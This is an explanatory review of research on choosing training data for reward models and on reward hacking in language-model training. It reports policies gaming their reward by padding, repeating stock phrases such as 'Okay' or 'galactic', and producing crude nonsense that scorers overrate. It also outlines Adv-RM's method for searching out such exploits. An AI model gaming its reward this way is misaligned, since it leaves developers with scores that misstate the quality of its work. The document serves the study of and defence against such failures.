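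Released reward models also depend on differences in average score between prompts. For six of them, the team subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, which leaves the order within each prompt unchanged. The responses selected with the adjusted scores were rated 0.07 to 0.33 points lower. Before this change, perfectly ordering the responses within each prompt could have raised the selected responses' ratings by at most 0.055 points, while better choices of how many responses to keep from each prompt could have raised them by 0.36 to 0.48. The usual benchmarks measure only the order within prompts.

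A developer who wants a filter should therefore measure the quality of what it keeps. Choosing among nine scorers by the quality of the responses they selected on held-out data, instead of by pair accuracy, gained 0.04 points, but the gain vanished when prompts whose four responses all had the same rating were excluded. In a preliminary test, language models fine-tuned on data from better and worse filters showed no difference, so the benefit to a trained policy remains unproven. Selecting by reward gap avoids the problem because the constant cancels when both responses answer the same prompt.

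### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, so the constant does no harm there. The spread of scores among the responses the policy is likely to write matters instead. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled responses.

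If all the likely responses have almost the same score, the gradient in PPO and similar methods is close to zero, even when the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so dividing the variance by eight doubles this minimum. Pair accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because it depends on the order of the scores and not on the distance between them.

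Their main experiment is close to a test of data selection. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback pairs, replacing between none and all of them with pairs of responses written by the policy itself, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. ArmoRM labeled all the pairs and served as the true reward. They put all the reward models on the same scale before measuring the variance.

| Prompts with pairs from the policy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
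|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |

A selector that validated on UltraFeedback would choose the reward model in the last row. That model is the least accurate on the responses it would have to score during policy training, and it has the lowest variance of the five. The half-and-half mixture is only 0.4 points less accurate on UltraFeedback, a difference that a small validation set couldn't detect, but 5.3 points more accurate on the policy's own responses.

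Razin and colleagues also altered the true reward to bring its scores closer together without changing their order. The policy's true reward rose significantly more slowly in training with this perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one round of policy training on UltraFeedback correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. The correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. These correlations come from only a few models, including the deliberately altered one, and the researchers don't claim that accuracy usually does harm.

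High reward variance isn't enough either. Among the public reward models tested, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies. A developer should therefore validate a reward model on pairs of responses sampled from the policy, check its variance on the same responses, and confirm the choice with a short policy-training run. When a reward model is used to pick the best of N responses, its variance doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

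### Self-confirming selection

In all these cases, the selection signal comes from data outside the selector. When a reward model rates the difficulty of its own training pairs, its errors can also determine which pairs it is trained on next.

In a set of 100 correctly labelled pairs, the longer response might be better in 70 and the shorter one in 30. A reward model that always prefers the longer response misranks those 30, so they look hard. If the developer drops the hardest 20 pairs and retrains, the longer response is better in 88% of the remaining pairs. Dropping ten more leaves only pairs in which the longer response is better. The model's accuracy on the retained pairs has then risen from 70% to 100%, but its accuracy on the original 100 is still 70%. If the developer filters the validation set by the same rule, validation accuracy will also reach 100%.

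Selecting hard pairs can also fail because training only on the 30 misranked pairs teaches the model to prefer shorter responses, which makes the other 70 pairs hard. As selection switches between the two groups, the model could alternate between preferring shorter and longer responses without learning when each preference is correct.

These are inferences from a toy example, but some existing methods could produce the same pattern. SamS gives a higher reward to pairs with a wide implicit gap, and training on a pair tends to widen its gap, so the scheduler might keep choosing similar pairs. It also explores uncertain pairs, which should weaken the effect. Gao and colleagues score each pair only with models that haven't trained on it, which stops a model from marking a pair as easy because it has memorised the label, but their models still share any bias in the dataset as a whole.

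ScaleBiO comes closer to demonstrating a loop, because its selector and its language models train together and affect each other. At both strengths of the planted shortcut, its final accuracy on new data was lower than that of a version with the same objective but fixed language models. But the two versions differ in other ways too, and ScaleBiO did better on new data early in training.

Filtering can also discard hard cases by mistaking them for faulty ones. To build their tool-use data, Li, Tu and their colleagues sampled responses from five language models and dropped every task that no model fully solved, reasoning that the task or its reference answer was probably wrong. That may often be true, but some of these tasks may have been too hard for the five models. The reward model then gets no training on the cases where its judgement would be most useful. Checking a random 100 of the dropped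 tasks by hand would show which explanation is more common.

When selection is repeated, the most important check is a validation set that the selector never filters. A developer can also exempt a random tenth of every batch from selection, so that no kind of pair disappears from training. It also helps to record how often the selector picks or drops each pair. If it keeps dropping the same pairs, people can relabel a sample of them.

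Another option is to compare the model's judgements with those of a different model. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, do this to evaluate reward models. They rescale each model's scores to between 0 and 1, find the response pairs for which two models differ most on the gap between the responses' scores, and ask an outside judge which response is better. With ten reward models and ten response pairs per match between two models, this takes only 450 judgements. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. They also report that training on such pairs can improve a reward model.

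The lowest-ranked reward model agreed with the judge on only 25% of its pairs, but it may not be worse than chance on ordinary data, because in most matches one model is right and the other wrong, and the ten agreement rates average 50%. The rescaling is also sensitive to outliers, since one extreme score shrinks all of a model's other gaps. The judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, so a reward model that shared the judge's biases would have had an advantage. Using people as judges would avoid that problem and would be affordable for a few hundred pairs.

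## Whether hard examples stop policies from exploiting a reward model

A policy in training shifts towards the responses that score highest, and these include the ones the reward model overrates most. Imagine that a policy can write 1,000 responses to a prompt and starts out equally likely to write any of them. The reward model scores 990 of them correctly, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other ten are worthless, but the reward model gives each of them a 2. About 98% of random pairs contain none of the ten, so pair accuracy is about 98%. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these averages as the developer lowers the penalty β:

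| Penalty β | Share of the ten overrated responses | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 69% | 1.62 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

When a policy exploits a reward model, the true quality of its outputs improves a little and then collapses, while its score keeps rising. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2022, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences, and called it over-optimization.

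If the training pairs contain none of the ten overrated responses, no rule for choosing among those pairs can correct the error. Picking the hardest pairs would only train the reward model on near-ties among the other 990. To prevent reward hacking, hard examples have to include the kinds of response that the policy will move towards.

### Rare responses and new policies

Including a response in one training pair may not be enough to prevent exploitation. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove this for DPO and two of its variants, using an example with three responses. A good response appears in most of the pairs, and a bad one rarely does. If their true rewards differ by 1, the bad response has a 27% chance of winning a comparison between them. If it appears in only one pair and wins, no other pair contradicts the label, so DPO lowers its loss by making the bad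 response more likely.

For a dataset of any size, there is at least a 10% chance that the trained policy's average reward is more than 0.15 below the best available policy's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 10% seems to be the 27% chance of a wrong label multiplied by a 37% chance that the bad response appears in exactly one pair, so the response has to become rarer as the dataset grows. The result also holds for any β, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which in this example is as likely to write the bad response as the good one.

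A selector that favours negative gaps could rank this mislabelled pair near the top. Rashidinejad and Tian do roughly the opposite, gradually changing the labels of pairs that appear unreliable until those pairs stop affecting the model. Combined with a more cautious training objective, their method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard.

Explicit reward functions for simulated robots had shown a related weakness a year earlier. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned a reward function from comparisons between clips of a running robot. A policy trained on the reward function at the same time and supplied new clips. They then froze the reward function and used it to train new policies from scratch. When the first policy got eight times as much training with the same number of comparisons, it ran better,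 but the new policies ran worse.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the well-practised policy supplied too many clips of good running and too few of the stages between bad and good. In a simpler task, reward functions gave high scores to places the first policy had rarely visited, and some new policies learned to go there. Averaging five reward functions prevented this. Extra practice did not have the same effect in the simpler task, so the effect may not be general.

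Choosing near-ties between two good responses could narrow a preference dataset in the same way. Language policies start from a capable model instead of random behaviour, which should make the problem milder. A developer who reuses a reward model with a different policy still runs this risk.

### How much a better scoring model helps

Retraining on hard examples is meant to make a reward model more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested what accuracy can achieve, using language models as judges that read two stories and write which is better. At each training step, the policy wrote two new stories, the judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, then rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess.

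Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched set-ups, the policy trained by the less accurate judge reached a higher peak Elo. Across all eight, its peak was 126 points higher on average. Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, losing 130 points compared with 60 for policies trained by the other judges. In a separate test, a reasoning judge's checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the same judge's checkpoint with 82.3% accuracy.

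Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. However, larger policies peaked earlier in training. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended at about step 460, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. More capable policies may find a judge's errors faster, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause.

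The ratings depend heavily on the larger judge, which is from the same model family and also answers without reasoning. When another model compared the best stories from two of the set-ups, it preferred the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge in only 42 of 80 cases. In one set-up, 94% of that policy's best-rated stories opened with the same line, so the policy may also have been exploiting the larger judge.

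In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show more clearly how a policy exploits a weak scorer. Their reward comes from rubrics rather than preference pairs. Each prompt's rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as facts that a medical answer should mention, and a language model called the verifier decides which ones the response meets. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

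A panel of three frontier models graded the same responses but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated how often all three panel models rejected the credit that the verifier had newly given on individual criteria since the last check.

| Verifier | Domain | Agreement with the panel on the untrained policy | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
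| Weak | Medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21% |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% |

This measure could rise without any more exploitation. As a policy stops improving, it earns fewer new credits that it deserves, so the verifier's random mistakes make up a larger share of new credits. But random mistakes wouldn't explain why the weak verifier's reward kept climbing while the panel's reward levelled off.

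The two policies differed in the same way on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The weakly verified policy peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The strongly verified policy was still improving at the last check, when it scored 0.316. Each version was trained only once, so the peak could easily fall at a different step in another run.

The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In about a third of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the verifier gave credit for only some of them. Hard examples of this kind could teach a verifier to check every part.

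Hard examples wouldn't correct a rubric that leaves something out. The panel preferred the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the original policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without one. The new answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward answers for including something. Preference labels can have a similar gap if labellers notice thoroughness more readily than errors.

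### Searching for responses that the reward model overrates

Adversarial training looks for a reward model's errors before the policy finds them. A developer searches for bad responses with high scores, adds them to the training pairs as rejected responses, and retrains. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this without human labels for explicit reward models. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

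1. Take the reward model under attack, R₁, and a second one, R₂, and put their scores on the same scale.
2. Train an adversarial policy by reinforcement learning to maximise R₁ − λR₂, where λ is usually above 1. If R₁ gives a response less than the ordinary policy's average score for that prompt, the response gets a low reward instead.
3. Keep only responses that R₁ scores above that average and on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary responses.
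4. Make each of these the rejected response in a new pair. The chosen response is an ordinary one that R₁ scores above average but below the adversarial response.
5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrain the reward model from the start, and attack it again.

With λ = 2, the adversarial policy gets a reward of 5.5 for a response that R₁ scores at 1.5 and R₂ at −2, but a reward of −2 for a response that both models score at 2. The attack therefore avoids errors that the two models share. In the main experiments, R₁ and R₂ differed only in the order of their training data, so if the labellers' preferences had led both to overrate long answers, the attack would probably miss that error.

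Every new pair has a negative reward gap under R₁. In a fixed dataset, a negative gap often suggests a wrong label, but here the second model's very low score is evidence that R₁ is wrong. Bukharin and colleagues checked this evidence against a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as ground truth. Disagreement between R₁ and the second model had a correlation of −0.70 with this ground truth on adversarial responses but only −0.05 on ordinary ones, so the labels are reliable only when the disagreement is extreme.

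Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a strict success when the reward model scored a response above the ordinary policy's average but the response's true score was in roughly the bottom 2.5%. Adv-RM met this standard on all 128 test prompts. It also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

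After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the retrained reward models took three times as many steps to start reward hacking as policies trained against ordinary ones.

Tripling the number of useful steps is a substantial gain, but it only delays exploitation. The exploits that Adv-RM finds are also unusually crude. After ordinary training against the original reward model for three times the optimal number of steps, a policy met the strict test on only 1.3% of prompts. Ordinary reward hacking may rely more on padding and stock phrases than on nonsense, so removing the worst errors might leave many milder ones in place.

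### Retraining on exploits from real policy training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried retraining with milder exploits. They trained a policy to act as a counsellor, using an explicit reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score rose throughout, but the policy's rating on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counselling sessions scored from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end, when about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". In a second experiment, on creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

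Their main method, Dynalize, does not change the reward model. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's responses and may add a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to reward, such as asking several questions at once. A second language model checks each new response for these habits, and the reward falls by 0.5 for each one it finds. With these penalties, the counselling policy peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmark, but two other judges agreed with it.

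Dynalize can only penalise a habit that has already appeared in the policy's responses, so the team also tested whether they could use the discovered habits to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs from responses written during training. In each pair, the chosen response had none of these habits, and the rejected response to the same prompt had at least one. They added these pairs to the original set of about 30,000, retrained the reward model, and used it to train a new policy.

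The new policy also exploited the retrained reward model. Its MindEval rating rose and then fell while its reward model score kept climbing, and most of the faults that emerged were different from those in the first run. Accuracy on test pairs was almost the same before retraining (78.48%) and after (78.61%), so accuracy did not reveal the old weaknesses or the new ones.

The experiment differs from Adv-RM in several ways that could explain the result:

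| | Adv-RM | Retraining by Baldo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the exploits | A policy trained to make two reward models disagree | A language model reading responses from policy training |
| New pairs | About 1,000 per round | About 15,000 |
| Did the reward model misrank every new pair? | Yes | Not required |
| Rounds of retraining | 2 | 1 |
| Test | The same attack, then policy training | Policy training and an outside benchmark |
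| Result | The attack failed, and hacking took about three times as many steps to appear | The policy found mostly new exploits |

The third row may matter most. Baldo and colleagues required each chosen response to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, but they didn't require the rejected response to score higher than the chosen one. So the original model probably already ranked many of the 15,000 pairs correctly. Such pairs get little weight in the gradient, so far fewer than 15,000 pairs may have provided useful corrections.

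Even so, the pairs may have partly worked, because most of the old faults didn't come back as new penalties. Some of those faults did reappear in another run with the original reward model, in which the policy held whole conversations. The comparison is loose because the training differed and the list of penalties depends partly on which responses the language model happens to read.

Bukharin and colleagues found that retraining delayed reward hacking, and Baldo and colleagues found that retraining didn't prevent it. These results are compatible because a reward model with 1,000 weaknesses may be much safer after a developer fixes the 50 easiest to find, but a policy that trains for long enough will still reach some of the others. Repeating the counselling experiment for several rounds, using only pairs that the current reward model misranks, would show whether the peak comes later each time.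 If it does, a developer could decide how many extra training steps justify another round.

Other evidence suggests that fixing known exploits does little about unknown ones. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built pairs in which one response is good and the other has a single hidden flaw, such as a fake legal authority or a missing caveat. They fine-tuned eight explicit reward models on a mixture of these and ordinary pairs. Accuracy on the kinds of flaw that each model handled worst rose by about seven percentage points on average, but by less than four for three of the models. Six of the eight models improved by about one point or not at all on a "style over substance" category held out of training.

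The fine-tuning set was small because it drew on only a fifth of 784 specialist pairs. Liu and colleagues improved the reward model much more by using the misranked pairs from the same source to edit it directly. They measured how the model's internal representation differed between the good responses and the flawed ones it preferred, then removed the direction of that difference from the final scoring layer. This raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 21 points, which suggests that a few hard examples can be enough to locate an error even when there are too few to correct it by fine-tuning. However, these results measure accuracy on pairs, not what happens when a policy trains on the edited model.

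*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that existing kinds of adversarial training often fail against types of attack not used in training. Combining several kinds gave stronger protection, and policies trained with the resulting reward models showed less reward hacking.

### Pairs from the policy's own successes and failures

Adversarial search and artificial edits both produce errors that the policy might never make. The alternative is to collect the policy's actual mistakes. Razin and colleagues had found that reward models judge a policy's responses more accurately when trained on them. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs built from a policy's own responses with artificial pairs, for models that describe images.

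Their reward model is a single scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model. To make the artificial pairs, they took a real caption and usually changed one detail, such as the color of the fence in "two brown horses beside a red fence." To make pairs from the policy's own answers, they had it answer each prompt 16 times, marked the answers right or wrong with a lightweight automatic check, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. They used 3,462 of these policy-written pairs, mostly for question answering and the rest for captioning.

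They then had each reward model choose the best of 16 captions. Reward models trained on artificial edits chose captions that mentioned objects missing from the image about as often as the policy's default captions did. The one trained on the policy's own answers lowered that rate by 5.1 percentage points. Choosing a reward model by benchmark score would have ruled this one out, though, because it did worse on standard benchmarks. It scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two models trained on edits.

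The result is limited because the same check labelled the caption pairs and measured the improvement. That check covers only certain objects, so the captions could contain other mistakes. An image-generation test that used a different check gave the result some support. Choosing among 12 images with a reward model trained on the policy's own results raised the pass rate by 5.4 points over a random choice, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 10.3. A reward model trained on artificial edits raised it by 2.5 points.

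Both responses in each pair need to come from the policy. When Li and colleagues paired human captions with the policy's captions and always marked the human one as chosen, the reward model scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%. It also picked captions with more missing objects than the alternatives did. The human and policy captions differed in length and style as well as accuracy, and the reward model apparently learned the style. Adv-RM's pairs could have a milder version of this problem, since a reward model might learn to reject missing punctuation without learning why the answer is bad.

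Choosing the best of 16 captions also optimizes much less strongly against a reward model than hundreds of steps of policy training do. The team didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning against the new reward model, which would directly test whether it is harder to exploit. The closest test was one round of DPO on pairs of the policy's own captions. The share of captions with missing objects fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a reward model trained on artificial edits picked the pairs, to 41.4% with pairs labelled by the automatic check, and to 41.2% with random pairs. The automatic labels therefore worked no better than random pairing.
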